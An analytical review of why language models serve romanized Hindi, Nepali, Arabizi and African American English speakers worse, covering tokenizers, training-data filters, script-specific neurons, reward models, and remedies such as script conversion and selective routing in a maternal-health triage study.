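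| Tokenizer | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| Sarvam-30B and 105B | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.09 |
| Sarvam-1 | 1.76 | 1.64 | 1.86 | 1.58 |

Romanized Hindi took 60% fewer tokens than Devanagari with GPT-4's tokenizer, but 8% more with GPT-4o's, which later OpenAI models also use. This is mainly because GPT-4o's tokenizer uses about two thirds fewer tokens for a Devanagari sentence. The number of tokens per word in Hinglish social media posts fell by only 9%.

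A tokenizer designed for Indian scripts can split romanized text into far more tokens than the same language in its native script. The one in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses 2.3 tokens per word for Tamil in native script and 6.0 for romanized Tamil. That test used a fixed romanization scheme, so the figure may differ for the spellings people actually type.

Token counts affect the price of a service even when they don't affect its accuracy, because companies that build on commercial models usually pay per token. Arimbur and colleagues estimate the monthly bill for an imaginary help desk that handles 100,000 chats with GPT-4o at about 57,000 rupees in English, 73,000 in Hinglish and 89,000 in Devanagari Hindi. Hinglish costs more than English partly because the Hinglish posts they measured had 8% more words than their English translations.

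### Why fewer tokens do not mean better understanding

A tokenizer built mostly from English can represent romanized Hindi compactly because it has thousands of Latin-letter pieces, but a low token count doesn't show what the model has learned about those pieces. *Bollyrics* gives the Hindi word "main" ("I") as an example of a clash with English. The word probably takes one token, but most of what the model has learned about that token concerns the English word.

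In the triage study, GPT-4o mislabeled a larger share of romanized messages than of native-script ones. Yet in the five of the study's languages that Arimbur and colleagues measured, its tokenizer uses between 30% fewer and 8% more tokens for romanized text than for native script. The largest reduction was in Punjabi, where GPT-4o recognized a smaller share of emergencies in romanized text than in native script. The messages came from different people, so the comparison is rough, but extra tokens can't explain the Punjabi result.

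Romanization can also remove information. In Nepali, पनि means "also" and पानी means "water", and both can become "pani". In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) romanized 1,233 sentences with a simple fixed scheme that ignores capital letters. Spellings shared by two or more words that were pronounced or written differently made up 13.8% of the text. In practice, people sometimes type "paani" for water, and readers can usually tell the words apart from context. The annotators in the triage study agreed about equally often in both scripts, so ambiguity seldom prevents people who know the language from understanding the text.

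Pant and colleagues also tested whether fertility helps a developer choose a model. They trained three small models on 9,000 romanized Nepali examples. Gemma 2 2B, whose tokenizer split words the least (2.72 tokens per word), did worst on every measure. This shows that other differences between models can easily outweigh fertility. It isn't evidence that low fertility is harmful, because Gemma was also the smallest of the three and had learned from the least text.

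An experiment with English written in unfamiliar letters separates token count from accuracy more clearly. In *CyrillicQA*, Thureck and Rüdian (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 790 two-choice questions about common misconceptions. They wrote every question in normal spelling, in dictionary phonetic symbols, and in Cyrillic letters, where "I am your father" became "Аи эм юр фадар".

| Form of the English text | Tokens per prompt (approximate) | Correct answers |
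|---|---|---|
| Normal spelling | 70 | 91.1% |
| Phonetic symbols | 240 | 90.5% |
| Cyrillic letters | 120 | 82.9% |

The phonetic version took more than three times as many tokens as normal spelling, with no significant loss of accuracy. The Cyrillic version took half as many tokens as the phonetic one and lost 8 points of accuracy. Thureck and Rüdian suggest that Cyrillic letters may direct the model to knowledge it learned from languages such as Russian. A simpler explanation is that the conversion made the words less distinct, for example by writing the "th" in "father" as a d. The questions are public, so GPT-5.2 may also have seen them in training, which would make all three scores too high.

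Higher token counts don't explain every gap in service between English dialects. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared tweets in African American English with standard English versions, using seven tokenizers. The dialect took 0.07 more tokens per word on average, or seven more in a 100-word message. But Indian and Singaporean English, produced by the same program that wrote the prompts for the audit of Rufus, Amazon's assistant, usually took fewer tokens than standard English. Rufus still gave significantly more unsure and incorrect replies to prompts in those two dialects.

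### Reading one character at a time

Yang also tested the tokenizer's role directly. A tokenizer's vocabulary includes single characters, so a researcher can give a model its text one character at a time instead of in the usual pieces. If those pieces caused the gap between dialects, the gap should shrink when the model reads both dialects one character at a time.

One test gave nine models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, about 1,200 problems in math, logic, programming and planning, each written in both standard and African American English. When the text was split into normal tokens, accuracy averaged about 3 points lower on the dialect versions. When it was split into single characters, the gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, and the overall change was not statistically significant. The models also predicted the dialect text with less certainty in 93% of the pairs, whether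 it was split into tokens or characters.

Yang concludes that the gap lies at least partly in what the models have learned. The test supports this, but it changes the tokens only when the model answers. The models had already learned from billions of words split into normal tokens, and uneven splitting during training could have left effects that a later switch to characters can't undo. To rule this out, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on characters and one on normal tokens.

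The gap also seems a little too large, since random typing errors, including the deletion of 15% of all characters, lowered the models' scores by at most 1.2 points. Dialect grammar may be harder for the models than badly damaged spelling, but some of the dialect problems may instead have changed in meaning. Yang found and corrected several errors in the test set. The check that paired texts had the same meaning was done on two other collections of texts, not on these problems.

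The same test might give a different result for romanized Hindi. For a model that reads single letters, khaya and khaaya differ by one token out of six, whereas normal tokenization can split them into less similar sequences. Reading by character could therefore help with irregular spelling, even though it does little for dialect grammar.

### What reaches the training data

Developers of language models collect billions of web pages and discard most of them. One common filter is a language identifier, a program that assigns each page a language label and a confidence score. A developer who wants Telugu text keeps the pages labeled Telugu with a high score.

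This works badly if the identifier has not learned to recognize romanized Telugu. *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (2023), a test of language identification for 22 Indian languages, reported that only one of the existing tools it considered could recognize romanized Indian text, and only in Hindi. A romanized Telugu post would get a wrong label or a low confidence score, and a filter would probably discard it. According to Benton and colleagues, large multilingual collections mostly lack romanized South Asian text. One of the best known, mC4, has romanized text in six languages, but Hindi is the only South Asian one, and reviewers have judged the romanized text to be poor quality.

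The result is a poor match for what people type. Pant and colleagues cite a Nepali sexual and reproductive health chatbot whose users wrote 61% of their queries in romanized Nepali and 23% in Devanagari.

If scarce data causes the gap, models should do better in languages with more romanized text online. Sharma and colleagues found that models wrote better romanized Hindi than romanized Telugu or Kannada, and they note that Hindi is by far the best represented of the three in public collections. Three languages are too few to establish a cause, however. The Egyptian tests are stronger evidence because extra training on text that included Arabizi halved the average loss.

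#### Filters that remove dialect

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic classifier to measure how much African American English remains in public training collections after filtering. The dialect's share of documents ranged from 0.0009% in a collection restricted to educational pages to 0.18% in one with little filtering.

These shares are rough estimates. Three native speakers read a sample of the documents the classifier had picked from one collection, C4, and found features of the dialect in fewer than half of them. Many of the others were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The true share could be even lower than the classifier's estimate, unless the classifier also missed many documents that contain the dialect.

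One version of C4 leaves out any page that contains a word on a list of banned terms. According to the counts in Deas and colleagues' study, this rule removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as African American English. Some of the removed pages were bad training material, and native speakers judged a smaller share of the remaining ones to be stereotyped or inappropriate. But the rule removes a page whether the banned word is an insult or part of casual talk between friends, so it also removes ordinary uses of the dialect.

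Newer filters use models to score the language, toxicity or quality of a page. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them, and 13 gave lower average scores to pages in African American English than to pages in mainstream English. The dialect pages were about a third shorter on average and may have covered different topics, so dialect may not explain all of the difference.

Much of the surviving dialect text is also unlike what speakers write. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-generated, and others were advertising posts in which companies imitated the dialect. About 12% of the documents overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on such text may learn an exaggerated version of the dialect, which could explain some of the caricatures described in the previous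 section.

No similar count exists for the romanized text that quality filters remove. Some of these filters measure how well a small language model can predict a page, and others compare the page with reference texts such as Wikipedia articles. Irregular spelling and casual chat would probably score badly on both, so a romanized page could pass the language filter and still fail the quality filter. Outsiders cannot check this for the leading commercial models because their training data is not public.

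### Separate neurons for separate scripts

A model trained on plenty of Hindi in Devanagari could in principle apply what it learned to romanized Hindi. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the two scripts activate the same parts of a model, using two Llama and two Gemma models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters.

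They looked for neurons, individual elements of a model's layers, that respond mainly to one language. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on text in each language. If qᵢ is language i's share of this activity, the neuron's entropy is

H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ.

Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of Hindi tokens and 1% of tokens in each of three other languages. Hindi's share of the total is 40/43, or 93%, and the entropy is about 0.33. A neuron equally active in all four languages would have an entropy of 1.39. The researchers selected neurons with low entropy and a clear main language. They repeated the analysis with sparse autoencoders, programs that break a layer's activity into simpler patterns, and got similar results.

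They then used a program to romanize the sentences and repeated the selection. They measured the overlap between two sets of neurons as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 100 neurons share 46, the overlap is 46/154, or about 0.3. For most languages, the overlap between native and romanized text was below 0.3, and the overlap between romanized text and English was close to zero. Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect, leaving an overlap of about 0.6 in the larger models. These neurons therefore depend far more on the script than on word order.

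One possible explanation is that the models had seen too little romanized text to connect it with the native script. To test this, the researchers had the models translate the romanized and native-script versions into English and scored how closely the results matched reference translations in meaning.

| Language | Llama 3 8B: native | Llama 3 8B: romanized | Gemma 2 9B: native | Gemma 2 9B: romanized |
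|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Both models translated romanized Russian almost as well as Cyrillic Russian, so they had clearly learned to process it. If lack of data were the only reason for the separate neurons, the two sets should have merged here, but they didn't. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models represent scripts separately even when they can process both well.

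The argument is much weaker for Indian languages. Llama 3 8B's score fell by two fifths on romanized Hindi and almost three quarters on romanized Urdu, so lack of data could still explain a good deal of the drop. The overlap between scripts also grew with model size, from about 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama to about 0.25 in the 8-billion-parameter one, as translation improved. It may grow further in larger models.

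The method also favors finding separation because it selects neurons that respond to few languages and ignores those that respond to many, which are the most likely to carry shared meaning. Low overlap among the selected neurons could therefore occur in a model that uses one set of neurons to identify the script and another to process shared meaning.

The Russian result also makes it doubtful that separate neurons cause poor service. If a model translates romanized Russian well despite the separation, the separation alone can't explain why it translates romanized Hindi badly.

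Some of these neurons seem to affect which language a model writes in. Verma and colleagues took the neurons that responded to Hindi in Devanagari but not to romanized Hindi, and set their activity to its average on English text. The smallest Llama model then often switched from Hindi to fluent English. Script-specific neurons may therefore contribute when an assistant answers in the wrong language, though the experiment didn't include user questions.

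### What a model would learn from dialect text

During training, a model predicts the next token, and its error determines how each of its parameters should change. The full list of changes is called the gradient. If two texts have similar gradients, learning from one should also help the model predict the other.

Yang calculated gradients for the 1,200 problems in nine models that had been pretrained but not post-trained. The table shows the average similarity between the gradient of a standard English problem and the gradients of other texts, where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

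| Text compared with a standard English problem | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A different problem in standard English | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with extra characters (5%) | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in African American English | 0.35 |
| The same problem with random capital letters | 0.34 |
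| The same problem with every other letter capitalized | 0.29 |

A problem in standard English had more in common with an unrelated standard English problem than with its own dialect version. The models also predicted the dialect less well, typically giving the correct next token a probability about 43% lower than in standard English. Yang takes these results as evidence that models don't learn equally from the same content in different dialects, and that the disparity begins in pretraining.

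The rows with changed capitals suggest a more modest reading, because random capital letters leave the content intact yet lowered the similarity slightly more than the dialect did. The gradient of a short text seems to depend mostly on its surface, and two standard English problems share their spelling, grammar and format even when their subjects differ. A better test would compare a dialect problem's similarity to its own standard version with its similarity to other standard problems. If its own version were no closer than the others, the shared content would be adding nothing to the similarity.

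Yang also didn't train any models, as the paper acknowledges, so the gradients show how more training text would change finished models rather than how the gap first arose. If surface form matters this much within English, it may matter more between Devanagari and romanized Hindi, which share no letters. A model that learns a fact from a Devanagari page might then be little better at answering a romanized question about it. This is a guess based on dialect data, though the separate neurons make it more plausible.

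### Reward models

Developers train an assistant to earn higher scores from a reward model. If that model often gives the higher score to the worse of two replies to dialect speakers, training would lead the assistant to serve them badly.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and counted a model as right if it scored the better reply higher. All 17 models were less accurate when rule-based programs had converted the prompts and replies into African American English. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

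Some of the errors involved safety. When a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in standard English, one reward model scored a refusal higher. For the dialect version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to a reply that supplied the number 1234. Another prompt, identical in both dialects, was about where to have a sick dog put to sleep. A different model scored a sympathetic answer higher when the replies were in standard English, but scored a flat refusal higher when they were in the dialect. Errors like these could train an assistant to miss harm in some messages and refuse harmless requests in others.

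The test converted the replies as well as the prompts into dialect, but assistants usually answer in standard English. A more relevant test would measure how well a reward model ranks standard English replies to a dialect prompt. The conversion may also have damaged some texts. In an earlier evaluation, speakers of the dialect rated text from one of the conversion programs only 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

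#### A preference for standard English

Mire and colleagues also compared scores for the same reply in African American English and standard English. All 17 models gave the standard English version a higher average score, whichever of the two dialects the prompt was in. An assistant trained with these models would learn to answer in standard English whichever dialect the user wrote in, and the same training could contribute to the silent correction of users' own text.

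Machine conversion may explain part of this preference too. The researchers also scored tweets and other texts that people had written in African American English, along with standard English versions written by people. Six models scored the standard English versions higher, nine scored the African American English texts higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts were not replies to a prompt, however, so they are an unusual test for a reward model.

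A preference for standard English replies is also less clearly a fault than a loss of accuracy, because many Black Americans in the surveys described earlier wanted standard English from an assistant in most situations. But a reward model that always penalizes the dialect would make an assistant less able to write it well for users who ask for it.

Yang tested ten more reward models in two ways. In the first test, the models scored single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in standard English, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". None of these is a sensible answer, so the result is weak evidence of how a reward model would score a real reply. But it makes it less likely that reward models mark down dialect words wherever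 they occur.

In the second test, each reward model scored the correct answer to a problem written in standard English or in African American English. Eight of the ten showed a significant difference on average, but all the differences were small and their direction varied. The models gave higher scores when programming problems were in standard English and when logic and planning problems were in African American English, and they showed no clear preference in math.

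Even a consistent difference of this kind might not affect training much. Common training methods compare several replies to the same prompt, so if a reward model took half a point off every reply to a dialect question, the best reply would still score highest. The 4-point loss of accuracy in Mire and colleagues' test is more worrying because it means the reward model ranked the worse reply higher more often.

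### Whether the dialect findings apply to Hinglish and Arabizi

There appears to be no public test of reward models on Hinglish, Arabizi or other romanized text. The nearest evidence comes from AI judges, which also score replies. In the study of romanized replies in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, the judge's scores differed widely from native speakers'. A reward model built on a similar language model could easily make the same mistakes.

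The likely cause also applies to romanized Kannada. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the human judgments that developers use to train reward models, and suggest that this explains part of the lost accuracy. Romanized Kannada is probably at least as rare in such data. It also has far less in common with standard English than African American English does, so a reward model trained on few examples of it can rely less on what it learned from standard English. For both reasons, accuracy should fall by more than 4 points.

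It is harder to say whether reward models' preference for standard English replies extends to Hinglish questions. A reward model might favor English replies to them, which would help explain why so many assistants switch to English. But the switching could equally come from pretraining or from fine-tuning on example replies that were mostly in English, and a reward model trained on Indian users' judgments might favor Hinglish replies.

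A developer could test whether the reward model misreads romanized questions by collecting a few hundred real Hinglish questions, each with two replies that Hinglish speakers have ranked. The reward model would score the same two replies after the question in English, in Devanagari and as the user typed it in Roman letters. If its scores matched the speakers' rankings less often only in the last case, the reward model would be at fault. If they matched equally often in all three, the developer could look for the fault in pretraining instead.

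## What narrows the gap, and what the remedies cost

A fault in pretraining or in a reward model can take a developer months to fix, and a clinic or bank that licenses the model can't fix it at all. But the clinic or bank can change the text or instructions the model receives, or ask the model twice. These remedies have produced some of the best results so far, though one made a model miss more emergencies.

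### Converting the message first

Script normalization converts romanized text to native script, or to English, before the model processes it. A converter would turn the loan question, "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?", into "यह लोन के लिए मुझे क्या करना पड़ेगा?" The assistant would answer the Devanagari version, and the service could then convert the answer back to Latin letters.

The maternal health triage study tested conversion with a script-aware prompt, which told the model to rewrite the message as clean native-script text, reason about it step by step, and then choose a label. Using this prompt for every message raised weighted F1 on romanized text from 75.9 to 77.7 for GPT-4o and from 70.5 to 77.1 for Qwen3-80B. With the ordinary prompt, the two models scored 78.5 and 78.2 on messages originally typed in native script, so by this measure conversion removed most of the gap.

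The results for emergencies were much worse. GPT-4o's emergency recall on romanized text fell from 64.3% to 51.7%, so it missed about 13 more of every 100 emergencies. Its recall fell in five of the six languages, including Kannada, where it went from 61.2% to 40.3%. Qwen3-80B's recall rose slightly overall but fell in Kannada and Punjabi.

The cause isn't clear. GPT-4o's recall also fell on messages already in native script, from 60.6% to 53.9%, so the change of script can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect the step-by-step reasoning. But in a separate test on 500 messages, GPT-4o had almost the same recall when it wrote a sentence or two before the label (60%) as when it gave the label first (61%). The rewriting may be the cause instead, because a model that tidies up a message can drop the detail that made it urgent.

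The benefit of conversion also depends on the converter's accuracy. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), a study of Bangla dialects, used fixed rules to turn romanized text back into Bangla script, and the rules got between 14% and 21% of the characters wrong. The study scored models' output with chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of letters and words match a reference text. Gemini scored 62.1 from the original Bangla script, 57.8 from romanized text and 55.6 from the converted text, so conversion made its output worse than leaving the text romanized. Mistral's scores followed the same pattern.

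In romanized Nepali, "pani" can mean "also" or "water". A fixed rule can't distinguish the two, but a model that uses the whole sentence often can. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) presents a model of this kind that converts romanized text in those two languages to native script. It outperformed rival systems, especially on irregular and mixed text, and with only 60 million parameters it would add little cost or delay. Its scores measure how closely the output matches correct native-script text, not how much it would improve an assistant's answers.

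Even a good converter sometimes makes mistakes, and an assistant that receives only the converted text can't detect them. Giving it the original as well would help. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that models classify text better when prompts contain both scripts, but they generally recommend converting native script to Latin letters, because tokenizers often split other scripts into meaningless fragments. That advice suited older tokenizers better than current ones. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses about as many tokens for Devanagari as for romanized Hindi, and in the triage study GPT-4o's weighted F1 rose when romanized text was converted to native script.

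### Giving doubtful messages a second look

The triage researchers' solution was to convert only the messages that the model had been unable to label. Their method, uncertainty-based selective routing, has three steps:

1. The model labels every message as the user wrote it, with the ordinary instructions.
2. If the label is "emergency" or "non-emergency", the service keeps it.
3. If the label is "insufficient information", the model gets the message again with the script-aware prompt, and the service uses the second label.

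| Model and method | Romanized: weighted F1 | Romanized: emergency recall | Native: weighted F1 | Native: emergency recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 75.9 | 64.3% | 78.5 | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, script-aware prompt for all | 77.7 | 51.7% | 77.7 | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, selective routing | 82.5 | 69.3% | 81.3 | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-80B, ordinary prompt | 70.5 | 63.9% | 78.2 | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-80B, script-aware prompt for all | 77.1 | 65.3% | 80.3 | 66.9% |
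| Qwen3-80B, selective routing | 76.4 | 71.5% | 80.7 | 68.7% |

Routing can't lower emergency recall, because the service keeps every emergency the first pass finds and the second pass can only add more. Using the script-aware prompt on every message, by contrast, can replace labels that were already correct. Routing also targets the labels most likely to be wrong. Only 2.4% of all messages lacked enough information, but GPT-4o labeled 24% that way and sent them to the second pass, so at most about a tenth of those were labeled correctly.

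The same rule limits what routing can achieve. If the first pass labels an emergency a non-emergency, the message never gets a second pass. With routing, GPT-4o still missed 31% of romanized emergencies.

Much of the improvement may have little to do with script. Routing raised GPT-4o's weighted F1 by 2.8 points and its emergency recall by 4.1 even on native-script messages, which needed no conversion. A second look at a message might therefore help without conversion, and a researcher could test this by leaving that step out. Routing still narrowed the gap between scripts. Qwen3-80B's weighted F1 on romanized text went from 7.7 points below its native-script score to 4.3 below, and GPT-4o's went from 2.6 points below to 1.2 above.

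Compared with using the script-aware prompt for every message, routing reduced GPT-4o's total output from 329,000 tokens to 249,000 (24%) and Qwen3-80B's from 668,000 to 319,000 (52%). The researchers report savings of 76% and 85%, but those figures are close to the share of messages that skipped the second pass, not the drop in total tokens. Routing still uses more tokens than a single ordinary pass.

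A second pass delays the reply, and romanized messages need one more often because models are more likely to label them "insufficient information." Routing therefore narrows the gap in accuracy but makes people who romanize wait longer on average. That is a good trade for a health service if the delay is a few seconds.

When a general assistant is about to ask a user to clarify, it could first convert the message and try again. The need for clarification would serve as the signal, since a general assistant has no "insufficient information" label.

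### Changing the prompt

Mazumder and colleagues compared several ways to have the model itself convert a question. In the two-step method, the model rewrites the question in English, in mixed language or in Latin letters in one call, then answers it in a second. In the one-step method, the model writes a translation or mixed-language version of the question and the answer in a single reply. A third method, Translate-in-Thought, prompts the model to convert the question silently and write only the answer.

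The table shows accuracy on the Hindi questions, which were in Devanagari, when the model translated them into English.

| Model | English question | Hindi question, no translation | Translation and answer in one reply | Silent translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 74.4% | 25.8% | 17.7% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 59.2% | 82.5% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.0% | 71.9% | 87.3% | 86.7% |
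| Qwen2.5 14B | 84.0% | 52.3% | 84.9% | 83.0% |

When they wrote out a translation, the three larger models came within 2 points of their English accuracy or slightly exceeded it. The smallest model got worse, probably because it couldn't translate reliably.

Writing out a conversion takes time. When Qwen2.5 14B romanized the question and then answered it in a second call, its average time per question rose from 0.34 to 0.71 seconds. Silent translation took 0.37 seconds, and on the other two large models it was faster than asking directly, which suggests that the prompt shortened their answers. Because the scoring depends on how a reply begins, some of the gain from silent translation may come from leaving out introductory words.

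Conversions failed in three main ways. The model copied the question or changed only its script, converted the name but left the rest alone, or spelled a name phonetically. For example, it converted a Bengali question about the capital of the Northern Territory to "uttar tiritori er rajdhani kothay abasthit?" and answered incorrectly. It answered correctly when its conversion kept the English words "North Territory" and "capital".

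All these questions were originally in native script, so the study doesn't show how well the methods work on text that users have romanized themselves. Translation into English is probably the most useful method for Hinglish users. Converting the text to Latin letters helped only a little, and these users already write in Latin letters.

Worked examples are even easier to add, but they help English users about as much. Das and colleagues found that three examples raised Sarvam-30B's accuracy from 64.2% to 71.0% in English and from 56.1% to 63.1% on the most heavily mixed text, so the gap shrank only from 8.1 points to 7.9. A service could add the examples only to Hinglish requests, which would raise Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on them to 67.6%, close to its 68.7% in English without examples. But this would narrow the gap by withholding examples that would also help English users.

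Including examples in the prompt may also make results worse. In the triage study's test on 500 messages, three examples left GPT-4o's weighted F1 unchanged but lowered its emergency recall from 53% to 48%. The sample is small, so the drop could be due to chance. A prompt with detailed rules and a list of emergency symptoms, but no examples, had an emergency recall of 61%. Clear rules about what counts as an emergency may help people who write in romanized text more than instructions about script do.

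Prompts can also make mixed replies sound more natural. According to Gupta and colleagues, giving a model a formal definition of code-mixing works better than telling it to act like a bilingual speaker. Limiting where the model may switch languages, for example to the edges of noun phrases, also helps. They regard prompting mainly as a tool for prototypes, because specialized fine-tuned models often still do better at tasks such as identifying the language of each word.

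### Training on several written forms

A more lasting remedy is to take a request with a good answer, write the request in English, Devanagari, several romanized spellings and Hinglish, and train the model to answer every version equally well. In triage, all versions of a message would have the same label. For open-ended questions, the advice should be the same, but the language and script of the reply can differ.

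In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English versions. They had three models rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models generally rated the dialect versions worse.

The bias was stronger when a model rated both versions side by side. The researchers measured it with Cohen's d, the average difference between the paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For DeepSeek-V3, Cohen's d was on average 52% higher in the side-by-side test. An employer who asks a model to compare two applicants may therefore get a more biased judgment than one who asks about each applicant separately.

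To reduce the bias, the researchers used counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, which trains a model to give the same output when only a feature that shouldn't matter has changed. They had Llama 3.1 8B rate the standard English tweets and used those ratings as the correct answers for both the tweets and their dialect versions. If the model rated a standard English tweet 4 for intelligence and its dialect version 3, training would push the dialect version's rating towards 4.

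When the model rated tweets one at a time, the difference shrank for half of the traits but grew for others, including intelligence and articulation. When it rated them side by side, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight. These counts are uncertain because the paper's summaries are inconsistent about which traits improved. Telling the model to rate both dialects fairly sometimes worked better, but its effect varied more between runs.

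The training data may explain part of the failure. The model was trained on single tweets, so it had no training in comparing two fairly. The pairs also appear to be the ones that Harvey and colleagues criticized, in which the dialect version is often more casual and contains more swearing. A reader might reasonably find the version with more swearing less polite, so training the model to rate both the same teaches it to ignore a real difference.

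Kondapally and colleagues studied stereotypes, not quality of service, but a health service that used their method would face a similar problem with its training targets. If it treated the model's native-script labels as correct, it would teach the model to repeat its native-script mistakes, and GPT-4o missed 39% of emergencies in native script. Labels from trained people would be better targets.

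Das and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models that did well on mixed text, but the training and test items came from the same artificial source. Both models scored 100% on breaking a question into smaller ones, although many different wordings could be correct. Such perfect matches suggest that the test items closely resembled the training items, so real users might benefit much less.

Other romanized training sets are artificial too. *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs* (2026) created 10,000 Nepali examples by running Devanagari text through a conversion program. In half of the examples, the instruction was translated into English and the remaining text was romanized, so that the model would learn to answer English instructions in romanized Nepali. Because the program spells each word the same way every time, developers could add several spellings of each word and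 real messages from users who consent.

Gupta and colleagues cite a study in which a small, filtered set of machine-generated code-mixed text trained a better model than the full set did. They also recommend using AI feedback after fine-tuning to make code-mixed replies more natural. That will work only if the AI judge can read Hinglish well, and the judges described earlier often misjudged romanized text.

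### Adding romanized text to pretraining

In *RomanSetu*, Husain, Dabre and colleagues (2024) trained a model on far more romanized text than fine-tuning normally provides. They continued pretraining Llama 2 7B, which had learned mostly from English, on about 500 million words in each of five Indian languages. They romanized all of this text with a program that imitates casual spelling, and added English text so that the model wouldn't forget English. They then trained the model on 120,000 romanized instructions per language. They also trained a second model through the same stages in native script.

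The romanized model matched or outperformed the native-script model on a range of tasks. Part of its advantage probably came from Llama 2's tokenizer, which used 7.4 tokens per word for Hindi in Devanagari but 3.0 for romanized Hindi. Newer tokenizers have largely removed that difference. The same program also romanized the test questions, so the study doesn't show how well the model would handle people's own spelling.

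Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, went further and trained small models from scratch on eight languages, including Hindi, Urdu and Tamil. Some models read each language in its usual script, while others read everything in Latin letters. They then fine-tuned the models on several tasks. One task was to identify what a user wants, such as to set an alarm, and the table gives the smallest models' F1 scores on it.

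| Script in pretraining | Script in fine-tuning and test | Hindi | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scripts | Usual scripts | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| Latin letters | Latin letters | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| Usual scripts | Latin letters | 33.5 | 45.3 |

Pretraining on romanized text gave the best results, and fine-tuning on it after the model had learned the usual scripts gave by far the worst. Yet a developer with a finished model would most naturally try fine-tuning.

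RomanSetu started from a different model, which may explain why this result seems to contradict it. Zhang and colleagues also found gains from romanized fine-tuning when the original model had learned only English. They conclude that it helps only if the model doesn't already know the language's usual script. In RomanSetu, Husain and colleagues also continued pretraining on hundreds of millions of words before fine-tuning, while the model in the last row was only fine-tuned on the task examples. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a small amount of romanized fine-tuning than against more romanized training in general.

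Training on romanized text alone isn't practical, because an assistant that serves the public also has to handle native script. Nile-Chat, which was trained on Egyptian Arabic in both scripts, is the most encouraging example for people who romanize. Its extra training halved the average loss in Arabizi without lowering accuracy in Arabic script.

### Which remedy to use

| Remedy | Best evidence on accuracy | Cost and delay | Who can act |
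|---|---|---|---|
| Convert every message | Higher weighted F1 in triage, but GPT-4o missed more emergencies | Extra processing for every message | Any service |
| Selective routing | Higher weighted F1 and emergency recall for both models | A second call for 16% to 24% of messages | Any service that can detect doubtful answers |
| Translate before answering | Near-English accuracy on Hindi factual questions | Up to about twice the time if the model writes out the conversion | Any service |
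| Add worked examples | Higher accuracy, but almost the same gap | A longer prompt every time | Any service |
| Fine-tune on several written forms | Mixed results for dialect bias | Training cost, then no extra delay | The developer, or a service with an open model |
| Continue pretraining in both scripts | Half the loss in Egyptian Arabizi | High training cost, then no extra delay | Mainly the developer |

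The best choice depends partly on how many messages a service handles. Suppose a second call costs a tenth of a cent and a quarter of messages need one. A clinic with 100,000 messages a month would pay $25 a month, far less than the cost of training a model. A company with a billion messages a month would pay $250,000, and might save money by paying for better training once.

Changes such as OpenAI's newer tokenizer and Sarvam's training on Indian languages have helped users of those languages, but neither has closed the gap. A clinic that rents a commercial model can't use activation steering, which requires access to the model's internals.

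A clinic can start with selective routing without waiting for the developer, and record the rates at which romanized and native-script messages need a second pass. When the developer releases a new model, the clinic can compare the two rates again and have people check a sample of first-pass labels to make sure the model hasn't just become more confident in its mistakes.
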